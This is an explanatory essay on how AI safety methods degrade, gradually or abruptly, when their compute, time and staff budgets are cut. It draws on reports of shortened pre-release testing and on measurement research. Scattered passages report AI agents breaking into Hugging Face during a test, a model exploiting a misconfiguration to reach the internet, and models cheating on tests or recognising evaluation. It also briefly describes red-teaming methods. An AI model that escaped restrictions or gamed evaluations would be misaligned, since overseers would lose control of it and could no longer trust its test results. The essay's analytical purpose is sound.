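# How AI safety methods lose protection when their budgets are cut: gradual decline or sudden collapse

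## What does it mean for a safety method to fail gradually or all at once?

AI safety methods are procedures that developers use to try to keep their AI models from doing harm. These methods take computing power, staff and time, and a developer who is short of any of these can save by doing less. How much safety is lost depends on how a method's protection, meaning the reduction in harmful outcomes it brings about, falls as its budget shrinks. Some methods may lose a little protection with every small cut, while others may keep their protection through several cuts and then lose it all at the next. Computer and nuclear power engineers encountered both patterns decades ago, and their terms are still used: graceful degradation for the gradual decline and cliff-edge effect for the sudden loss.

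### Four methods and what they cost

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs built to make it fail, so that it learns to resist people who look for such inputs. The developer first searches for these inputs, which might be images with slightly changed pixels that a classifier mislabels, or wordings that get a language model to answer a request it should refuse. The developer then trains the model to respond correctly to them, and repeats both steps because the retrained model has new weak spots. Computing power is the main expense. If the search takes ten passes through the model before each training update, the update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

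In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If they find a fault before release, the developer can fix it before a fraudster finds it. Testers write prompts, hold long conversations, plant traps in documents the model will read, and record what worked. Automated attackers can do the same many thousands of times. Red-teaming budgets pay for skilled testers' time, specialists such as chemists or speakers of less common languages, and computing power for the automated attempts.

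Preference-data collection supplies the examples from which a model learns what people want. In each comparison, a worker, or sometimes another AI model, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer, and then trains the main model to score well with it. The workers must be paid, and wages are higher when the judgement requires a doctor or a programmer. Instructing the workers and checking their work also takes calendar time. If the method fails, the main model may help with dangerous requests, flatter its users or mislead them. Poor data can also lead to over-optimisation, where the developer trains the main model so hard against a faulty reward model that its score rises while the true quality of its answers falls.

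An interpretability audit looks for faults that a model's ordinary answers do not reveal, such as an objective that the model picked up in training and conceals. Auditors examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer, and usually also run behavioural tests and search the training data. One of their tools is the sparse autoencoder, which splits the activations into many features, some of which people can interpret. An auditor might notice, for example, that a feature associated with deceit is active during an innocent-looking answer. The work requires scarce specialists, time, access to the model's internals and computing power to build the tools.

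### Changing the model and learning about it

Adversarial training and preference-data collection are training methods, so a developer who spends less on them releases a model with weaker built-in defences. Red-teaming and interpretability audits are testing methods, which don't change the model by themselves. If a developer halves its testing, it releases the same model but knows less about it.

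A test gives protection only if it finds the fault and somebody then retrains the model, adds a filter or holds back the release. Suppose an audit has a 60 per cent chance of exposing a certain fault, and the developer acts on half of such findings. The audit then prevents the harm 30 per cent of the time. If the developer keeps every auditor but dismisses the engineers who make the repairs, the figure drops to zero although the audit budget is intact. Milder cuts also multiply. If the chance of finding the fault and the capacity to repair it each fall to 80 per cent of their former level, 64 per cent of the protection remains.

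A second difficulty with thin testing is that a brief test that finds nothing can look much like a long one on paper. Hardware designers faced the same problem. In *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing*, a 1973 survey from the Stanford Research Institute, Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues wrote that a system designer can assume only as much reliability as testing can demonstrate, even though the device may be extremely reliable. They put the practical limit at that time between one failure in a million hours and one in ten million. If a component failed less often than that, the designer had no way to show it. Similarly, a developer with a small testing budget may have a safe model but only enough evidence to support a modest claim about its safety.

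The division is not strict. Developers often use a red team's findings in adversarial training, and when they do, cutting the red team's budget also affects the model, after some delay.

### Where the two terms come from

Graceful degradation began as a goal for computers that had to keep running. *D825* (Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues, 1962) described the idea, though not by that name, in a paper about a military computer that Burroughs had built for the US Naval Research Laboratory. The designers ruled out a single computer because the failure of any part would disable the whole machine. They also disliked schemes in which one master computer directs the others, because losing the master would stop everything. They chose interchangeable modules, with up to four processors and sixteen memory units. When a module failed, the others carried on, perhaps more slowly.

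By 1973 Neumann and colleagues were using the words "graceful degradation of performance", and they described the possible effects of a fault as ranging from complete tolerance, where no wrong result is visible outside the system, to total collapse. Spare equipment alone was not enough to prevent an outage. One of their cases is the New York Stock Exchange's market data system, which ran on two computers. One morning in February 1972, computer A crashed four minutes into trading, and B took over within seconds with no loss. Staff repaired A and copied the contents of B's storage drum onto it, including a record that had become faulty. When B came to read that record, it halted and control passed to A, which halted on its own copy. The outage lasted 29 minutes, the worst in seven years.

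In *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, Shelton and Koopman (2002) define graceful degradation more exactly. They assign a system a utility, which is highest when all its components work and zero when all have failed. The system degrades gracefully if failures of components and subsystems reduce its utility gradually, and it is "brittle" if any single failure reduces its utility to zero. Their example of a lift shows that one system can tolerate some failures and be disabled by others. They count 124 components in the control system for a ten-storey building. Of these, 91 can fail in any combination and the lift still does its basic job. For example, without the dispatcher, which decides where the car should go next, it stops at every floor. Losing any one of another twelve, including the door motor and the emergency brake, counts as complete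 failure. The rest can partly stand in for one another.

Even a system designed for graceful degradation can crash. Borgerson and Freitas (1975), in *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems*, listed resource exhaustion as one of four causes of crashes. A computer may keep running as it loses one module after another, then stop when too few are left. Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, distinguishes degraded service from failure, which begins when results become untrustworthy or late. He adds that worse states are easier to recognise. A failed computer is usually obvious, while finding a fault takes extensive testing.

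The other term, "cliff-edge effect", comes from reactor safety. It means an abrupt change from one plant state to another, severely abnormal one after a small deviation in some parameter. *'Cliff edge effects' in safety justification and operation of NPP units*, a paper from the Russian reactor designer OKB Gidropress, describes one example, the departure from nucleate boiling. Water boiling on the metal cladding of a fuel rod forms small bubbles, which carry heat away very well, and the rod cools normally until shortly before the heat reaches a critical value. Past that value, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the rod, and the temperature of the cladding jumps.

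Floods can behave the same way. Water that stops just short of a plant's emergency generators does them no damage, but slightly higher water can disable them all at once. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. When engineers cannot remove such a threshold, they can leave a margin below it. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists adequate margins against these cliff-edge effects among the lessons of the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency later revised its design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, to require an adequate margin against external hazards in general and so avoid cliff-edge effects, where the earlier wording had dealt with earthquakes. The standard also requires a further margin, against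 natural hazards worse than those in the design, for the equipment that is the last barrier to a large radioactive release.

An AI safety method degrades gracefully if a small budget cut causes only a small loss of protection anywhere in the range under consideration. It has a cliff edge if, at some point in that range, a small cut causes a large loss. These borrowed terms fit imperfectly because, unlike lift components or boiling water, people who attack AI models can respond to news of a weakness and may look for whatever a developer has stopped checking.

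### The degradation curve

Let b be the budget as a fraction of its full level, and let P(b) be the protection a method gives at that budget, defined as the harm that would occur without the method minus the harm that occurs with it. The degradation curve plots P against b. Researchers can't observe the same world both with and without the method, so they use proxies. A common one is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked requests, on which the model misbehaves.

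Two quantities describe the curve. Retention is P(b)/P(1), the share of the original protection that survives a cut to b. Local elasticity is

E(b) = d ln P / d ln b = (b/P) × (dP/db),

which is roughly the percentage of the remaining protection that disappears when the remaining budget falls by 1 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, protection and budget shrink in proportion; below 1 protection shrinks more slowly than the budget, and above 1 it shrinks faster. If the elasticity is the same all along the curve, halving the budget leaves a retention of 2 to the power −E.

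Suppose a method prevents 1,000 harmful outcomes a year at full budget. The figures that follow are invented. With diminishing returns, protection (P) rises steeply from zero and then flattens as the budget (b) grows, because early spending does the most good; here P is proportional to the fourth root of b. With a straight line, every unit of budget adds the same protection. With an S-shaped curve, protection stays near zero at small budgets, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near full budget. This might happen if a method needs several things in place before it works at all. Here P is proportional to b⁸/(b⁸ + 0.6⁸).

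| Budget kept | Diminishing returns | Straight line | S-shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 974 | 900 | 979 |
| 50% | 841 | 500 | 192 |
| 25% | 707 | 250 | 1 |

Halving the budget costs 159 prevented outcomes under diminishing returns, 500 on the straight line and 808 on the S-shape. The row for 90 per cent is the awkward one. After a trim of a tenth, the S-shaped method looks the safest of all to cut. Its elasticity at full budget is 0.13, against 0.25 for diminishing returns and 1 for the straight line. A manager who tried a small cut, saw almost no loss and inferred that larger ones would be harmless would be right about one of these methods and badly wrong about the S-shaped one, where nearly 600 of the 1,000 prevented outcomes disappear between 70 and 50 per cent of the budget. (Real curves come with noise, and the choice of measure can make a smooth decline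 look abrupt.)

Elasticity can also mislead when the budget is close to zero. On the S-shaped curve, it approaches 8 there even though hardly any protection is left to lose, so it needs to be read together with retention.

The floor is the smallest budget at which a method gives useful protection, and someone has to decide what counts as useful. If the developer sets the minimum at 300 prevented outcomes, the floor is 54 per cent of the full budget for the S-shaped method, 30 per cent for the straight-line method and just under 1 per cent for the method with diminishing returns. A method can have a floor without a sudden drop in protection. The straight-line method declines steadily, and it has a floor only because the developer chose a minimum. The S-shaped method's floor lies on the steep part of its curve, so a small error in locating it can mean a large loss of protection.

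### More than one budget

So far b has been a single number, but a safety method draws on several budgets: compute, calendar time, staff hours, data and access. Protection depends on all of them, so the curve for each budget holds only while the others stay fixed. A method can lose protection gradually as one budget is cut and suddenly as another is, much as the lift still works without its dispatcher but fails without its door motor.

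If an interpretability audit has fewer staff hours, the auditors might follow up fewer leads and miss somewhat more. If they lose access to the model's activations, they can still question the model and watch its behaviour, but they can no longer examine its internals. A red team that makes a third fewer attempts may still find most of the same faults. If it lets go of its only Swahili speaker, who may account for a tiny share of the payroll, it could miss nearly everything that goes wrong in Swahili.

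The effect of cutting one budget also depends on the others. Extra computing power for automated attacks is of little use if nobody has time to read the results, so a developer short of readers would lose almost no protection by cutting compute but a lot by cutting reading time. Once it has hired more readers, the opposite may be true. The size of a cut, such as 30 per cent of safety spending, therefore does not determine how much protection is lost, because the same saving can come from shortening all contracts or from closing one small team whose work the others needed.

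## How are safety budgets cut in practice?

Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety. Most public evidence of cuts comes from model testers, some of whom talk to journalists, and from dates in system cards, the safety reports published with new models. This evidence covers testing before release far better than training, and calendar time better than staff or compute.

### From months to days at OpenAI

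GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the usual point of comparison. According to the Financial Times (2023), a red team tested the model over six months. One member, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With plug-ins that supplied scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, the model also found a place to make the compound. OpenAI used the findings to keep such answers out of the wider release.

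OpenAI cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), which summarised the newspaper report *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and others outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* noted that someone testing o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", said a tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

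According to TechBriefly, a person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. This is one person's recollection, and the GPT-4 testers had to work out their methods as they went, so later testers may find the same things sooner. But if some dangerous capabilities take weeks of probing to find, a one-week test will miss them however well the testers use the week. The figures of six months and a few days are also not directly comparable, because six months is the length of a whole programme and individual experts may have worked for only part of it.

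The testers complained that testing was shallow as well as rushed. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning, in which testers train a copy of the model further on specialised material to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. Such tests require custom datasets and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had done them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for instance, gave a fine-tuning result for the earlier GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI also let testers work on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a different version from the one tested.

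OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also said that no common standard required fine-tuning tests and that it documented its methods openly.

Automation is a serious argument for shorter tests, but it would have to save a lot of time. If a test shrinks from about 180 days to six, each day must accomplish what about thirty did before. That is plausible for repeating known attacks, but much less so for White's kind of work, where an expert has to think of a danger before anyone can automate a test for it. The Decoder doesn't report how much of the old testing the new tools replaced, so the loss of protection could have been anywhere from slight to severe.

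### How long outside testers get

System cards allow a rough check on the testers' complaints. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen researched it with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers to consult the original sources. In the table, METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

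| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time, as miclchen lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch (inferred) |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks (sources differ) |
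| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The testing periods drop sharply between GPT-4o and the o1 models but do not fall steadily after that. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025 and then fell to two. Testers of the same model can evidently get very different amounts of time, since METR had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, while the tester in the newspaper's account had less than a week with o3.

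The table's weaknesses could bias it in either direction. Many developers disclose no duration, and those that do may be unusual. The GPT-4o figure describes a red-teaming programme rather than one evaluator's access. Evaluators may also work for only part of their access period. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, and the system card states only that this included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

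The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI states that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure as often necessary for substantially novel systems. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, which is 75 per cent of 20 business days, and one week with GPT-4.5, which is 25 per cent. UK AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15 per cent. These percentages measure only the time budget, and the share of protection that remained may have been quite different.

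In one case, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, had less time than it needed to produce any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, before a launch on 5 February. Apollo judged that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment, according to the system card passage that miclchen quotes. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment but with evidence from other testers.

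### Rationed access and dearer tests

By July 2026 the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI. Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now had days instead of weeks for testing. They also said that researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer capped the number of requests.

When teams share access to a model, shortening the access period reduces each team's testing even further. As a made-up example, suppose a developer allows 1,000 requests an hour over one connection. A team with sole use of it for 20 days can make 480,000 requests. If the period is cut to five days and four teams share the connection equally, each can make 30,000, which is a sixteenth as many requests in a quarter of the time. A table of access periods would not include this difference, because one tester may be able to make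 many times more requests in a week than another.

Tests have also become more expensive, so a flat budget buys less. Harder benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems, use more compute, and some require expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the tests.

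Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated, so testers need more effort to learn the same amount. Chan also said that testers get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily and they have to stay on good terms with the developers. In effect, the company being tested sets much of its testers' budget of time and access.

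### Pauses and delays in 2026

Developers have also given safety work more time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. The company used the pause to attack and strengthen its own research systems and to extend its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a large ongoing commitment for a developer short of chips.

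OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

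More calendar time does not always mean more of every kind of testing. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI halted evaluation of its most capable models as well as training, and put its effort into containment.

Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that build more capable models to projects that include alignment (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude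 model pretraining to January*, 2026). That transfer is the clearest increase in staff hours among the measures here.

Six weeks is a significant delay when, according to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay comes before training begins, so it does not by itself give outside testers more time with the finished model. ABC News also reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a testing period of the same length has to cover about twice as much change.

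Developers can reverse voluntary slowdowns as easily as they announce them. After the first slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### Is the time before release the right time to protect?

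A shorter test before release matters less if the developer has moved the effort to an earlier stage. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for this move. A carmaker can crash-test a car before selling it because the danger lies mainly in its use by customers. But a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company, so a test in the last week before release comes too late. By then, thieves could have stolen the model, employees could have misused it, or it may have pursued unintended goals during training or internal use.

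METR recommends putting more emphasis on earlier tests, monitoring, security and openness "instead of more pre-deployment testing". The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing, supports its point. But METR also calls testing before release crucial and does not want developers to stop it. Its argument is about where to put additional effort, and would justify cutting pre-release testing only if the developer spent the savings on safety work earlier in the process. In the newspapers' accounts, none of the eight people who complained mentions such a shift.

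### What the new rules guarantee

Outside testers may soon depend less on companies' goodwill. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. An Illinois law goes further and requires large developers of advanced AI to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

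These rules require an auditor and, in Illinois, set how often one must report, but they don't set a minimum number of days, staff hours or requests for each model. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 within about nineteen weeks, so a yearly audit could miss several releases in a row unless the auditor also examined models between reports. The European code's 20 business days come closest to a minimum amount of testing, but they are guidance and apply only to "most" risks and methods. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. That would ease the rationing that testers described to Axios, and Anthropic has already begun to work with such evaluators.

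### What goes first

As far as public evidence shows, the time given to outside testers is usually the first thing to shrink. Testing is the last step before a release, so if earlier work overruns and the launch date holds, the testers lose days. A developer can shorten their window without dismissing anyone or cancelling a contract. By the testers' accounts, the next things to be cut are their access and slow, specialised work such as fine-tuning tests, which a short window tends to rule out anyway.

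The evidence points to cuts in outside testing partly because outside testers are best placed to complain. If a developer bought fewer preference comparisons for its reward model, or ran a less thorough search during adversarial training, no access date in a system card would reveal the cut and no outsider would have a reason to complain.

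## How can a gradual decline be told from a cliff?

Even a developer that knows exactly what it has cut can misjudge the effect, because the same model can appear to lose its defences gradually on one measure of protection and suddenly on another. Researchers met this problem earlier, when debating whether language models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow. Much the same checks apply to an apparent drop in protection as a budget shrinks.

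### Drops that come from the measure

Suppose a fraudster needs a model's help with ten steps, a single refusal ruins the plan, and the chance of help at each step doesn't depend on the others. If the model helps with each step 99 per cent of the time, it helps with all ten about 90 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, that falls to about 35 per cent. The table extends this invented example. With each row, the developer cuts safety training a little further and the model becomes more likely to help.

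| Chance of help with each step | Average steps helped with, out of ten | Chance of help with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The average rises by about one step with each cut, but the chance of a completed fraud barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A tester who counted only completed frauds would therefore see little harm from the first two cuts and severe harm from the last two.

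A pass mark can also make a gradual decline look like a cliff. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score rises smoothly with a model's scale *s*, for instance as *a* log *s* + *b*, but a benchmark records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Suppose a developer calls a model safe when its attack success rate is below 5 per cent, and three equal budget cuts raise the rate from 3.5 to 4.2, 4.9 and 5.6 per cent. The developer's records will show three safe models and then an unsafe one.

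In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined reports of "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones suddenly have. They argued that the models improve smoothly and that the choice of measure makes the improvement look sudden. Let p be the chance that a model gets one token right, where a token is a word or part of a word, or here roughly a digit. They assumed for illustration that p rises smoothly with the number of parameters N, as p = exp(−(N/c)^α) with c positive and α negative. If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, accuracy is about p^L, which bends sharply when L is large. The average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which changes much more evenly.

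"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way the ability is scored. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only fully correct answers counted, the models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly as they got larger, on answers of four or five digits. When the same outputs were scored by how many digits needed changing, the improvement was smooth. Others had claimed many emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks, but the paper found that more than 92 per cent of those claims rested on two pass/fail measures. It also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by applying harsh measures to them.

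A small test set can also make a gradual change look like a cliff. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic questions and found that even the smallest models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, scored above chance. A safety tester who runs 100 attacks has a 61 per cent chance of seeing none succeed when the true success rate is 0.5 per cent, and a 13 per cent chance when it is 2 per cent. A success rate that doubles with every budget cut could therefore look like zero for several cuts and then appear to jump.

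### When the drop is real

Jason Wei, who co-wrote the BIG-Bench paper, has defended the original reports by arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Many harms also depend on complete success. A fraud that fails at the ninth step has no victim, and an exploit that almost works gives no access. Since protection means fewer harmful outcomes, the last column of the table is the one that matters for a budget decision, and a sudden rise in completed frauds is a cliff even if the model changed gradually. The smoother measure is still worth recording because it gives warning. A developer that saw the per-step rate climb from 50 to 70 per cent could have predicted the rise in completed frauds.

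A smooth measure only helps if the tester knows how it relates to the harm. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, objected that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when. Wei likewise stresses in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that one can't easily predict emergence by extending the curves of smaller models.

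Some jumps also still appear when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with two continuous measures, the probability a model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of its probabilities. All three began to improve once the model's pre-training loss, its average error at predicting text, fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Because these breaks occur together, they are hard to attribute to any single measure.

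The statistic behind part of the mirage argument also has a weakness. Schaeffer and colleagues scored suddenness by dividing the range of a model family's results by a typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent score 8.5, which is below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is plainly a jump. On balance, the mirage argument gives good reason to distrust a drop seen only on a pass/fail measure, but it doesn't show that all drops are illusions.

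### What an average can hide

A smooth average may consist of many separate cliffs. Suppose a red team looks for 100 kinds of fault, and finds each kind reliably above a certain budget and never below it. If those thresholds are evenly spread between zero and the full budget, the team misses one more kind of fault with each cut of 1 per cent of the original budget, and its average detection rate falls in a straight line. But anyone harmed by one of those faults lost all of the red team's protection against it in a single cut.

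Average performance across training runs can change gradually even when individual runs mostly either succeed or fail. Each run begins from a random seed, a number that fixes chance elements such as the model's initial weights, and most studies plot only one run at each scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add long numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. As model size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

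Their next experiment varied a data budget. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, reset part of it at random 80 times, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around 25 per cent, the level of random guessing, or better. At 10 per cent, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above the guessing level. The split also appeared in the models' loss, a continuous measure, so pass/fail marking did not cause it.

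The skill in this experiment had nothing to do with safety. But if a safety method behaves the same way, cutting its data may smoothly reduce the average protection across 80 runs, even though each run produces a model with nearly all of the protection or nearly none. A developer releases only one model, so chance would determine which kind it gets. Researchers should therefore plot every run as well as the mean.

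An average over prompts can be just as misleading. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests on Meta's Llama 2 chat models at 49 settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20 per cent except at the most random settings. But many requests had become less likely to succeed, while others had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, so an attacker who could try each request 49 times did much better.

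Losses can also look large or small depending on the baseline. Suppose attacks succeed 90 per cent of the time without adversarial training, 1 per cent with the full budget and 4 per cent after a cut. Protection has fallen from 89 percentage points to 86, so the method retains 97 per cent of its protection and the loss looks small. But successful attacks have quadrupled, from 10,000 to 40,000 a year if people make a million attempts. A report that gave only the retention figure or only the increase in successful attacks would mislead.

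### Effort to reach a fixed target

Researchers can also study the curve by fixing the level of protection and measuring the budget needed to reach it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines the alignment burden as the amount of a given resource that a given method needs to bring a model from a given starting point to a fixed safety target. If the target is the least protection a developer considers useful, the burden is the method's floor. Canale instead examines how the burden grows with a model's size N, and proposes the law B_r(N) = a_r N^(α_r) for each risk r. An exponent below 1 means the burden grows more slowly than the model.

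Canale proposes three ways to measure the burden. The first is to count the distinct failures that a fixed red-teaming procedure finds on a fixed budget, since each one must then be corrected. The second is to measure the training data or compute needed to bring the rate of bad behaviour under the target, and the third is to measure how much capability the model loses in reaching that target. All three have blind spots, because the count depends on how good the red team is, the training effort depends on the training recipe, and the capability loss depends on the tests used to measure it. Canale recommends using at least two and treating any disagreement between them as information.

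The budget needed to reach one safety target gives only one point on the degradation curve, so a researcher looking for a cliff needs to test several targets. For example, if a model needs 400 training examples to bring its attack success rate down to 20 per cent, 2,000 to reach 10 per cent and 10,000 to reach 5 per cent, protection declines gradually as data is cut. If it needs 400, 420 and 440 instead, there is a cliff, because cutting the data from 440 examples to 400 raises the rate from 5 to 20 per cent.

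Relative and absolute targets can also give different results here. In a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models, Canale measured how much training was needed to reduce false answers to 10 per cent. In one version of the analysis, the compute required grew with model size with an exponent of only 0.09, so a model ten times larger needed about 1.2 times as much. Much of the larger models' apparent advantage came from starting closer to the target. Before any correction, the smallest model gave 53 per cent false answers and the largest 12. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, which means a model ten times larger needed about 3.7 times as much compute.

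Canale also separates observed, audited and true alignment. Observed alignment is what the developer's usual evaluation reports. Audited alignment also counts the faults that a further audit finds, and true alignment would count every fault, including those nobody has found. Cutting an audit budget can raise audited alignment, because a weaker audit finds fewer faults. Suppose a developer has found and corrected 80 faults and 20 remain hidden. Its usual tests show nothing wrong, so observed alignment is 100 per cent. An audit that finds 80 per cent of the hidden faults turns up 16, so audited alignment is 80/(80 + 16), or 83 per cent. If cuts reduce the detection rate to 20 per cent, the audit finds only four and audited alignment rises to 95 per cent. True alignment is 80 per cent in both cases.

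### A budget sweep, step by step

Canale's protocol compares models of different sizes, but most of it also applies to an experiment that compares different budgets for the same safety method. Before starting, the researcher should publish the measures, the budget levels, the analysis and a definition of a cliff. The definition might be a budget cut of ten percentage points that removes more than a quarter of full protection. Without that definition, the researcher could look at almost any uneven curve afterwards and call one of its drops a cliff.

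The researcher then varies one resource and spaces its levels logarithmically, so that each is a fixed fraction of the one above, for example 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent. This spacing covers a wide range with few runs and puts more of them at small budgets, where floors are likely to be. All other resources and settings stay the same. This is difficult because many developers lower the learning rate (the size of each training update) towards the end of a run. A model examined halfway through such a run is not equivalent to one trained on half the data. Canale's pilot kept the learning rate constant, so it was reasonable to test the same run after 0, 32, 64 and more examples.

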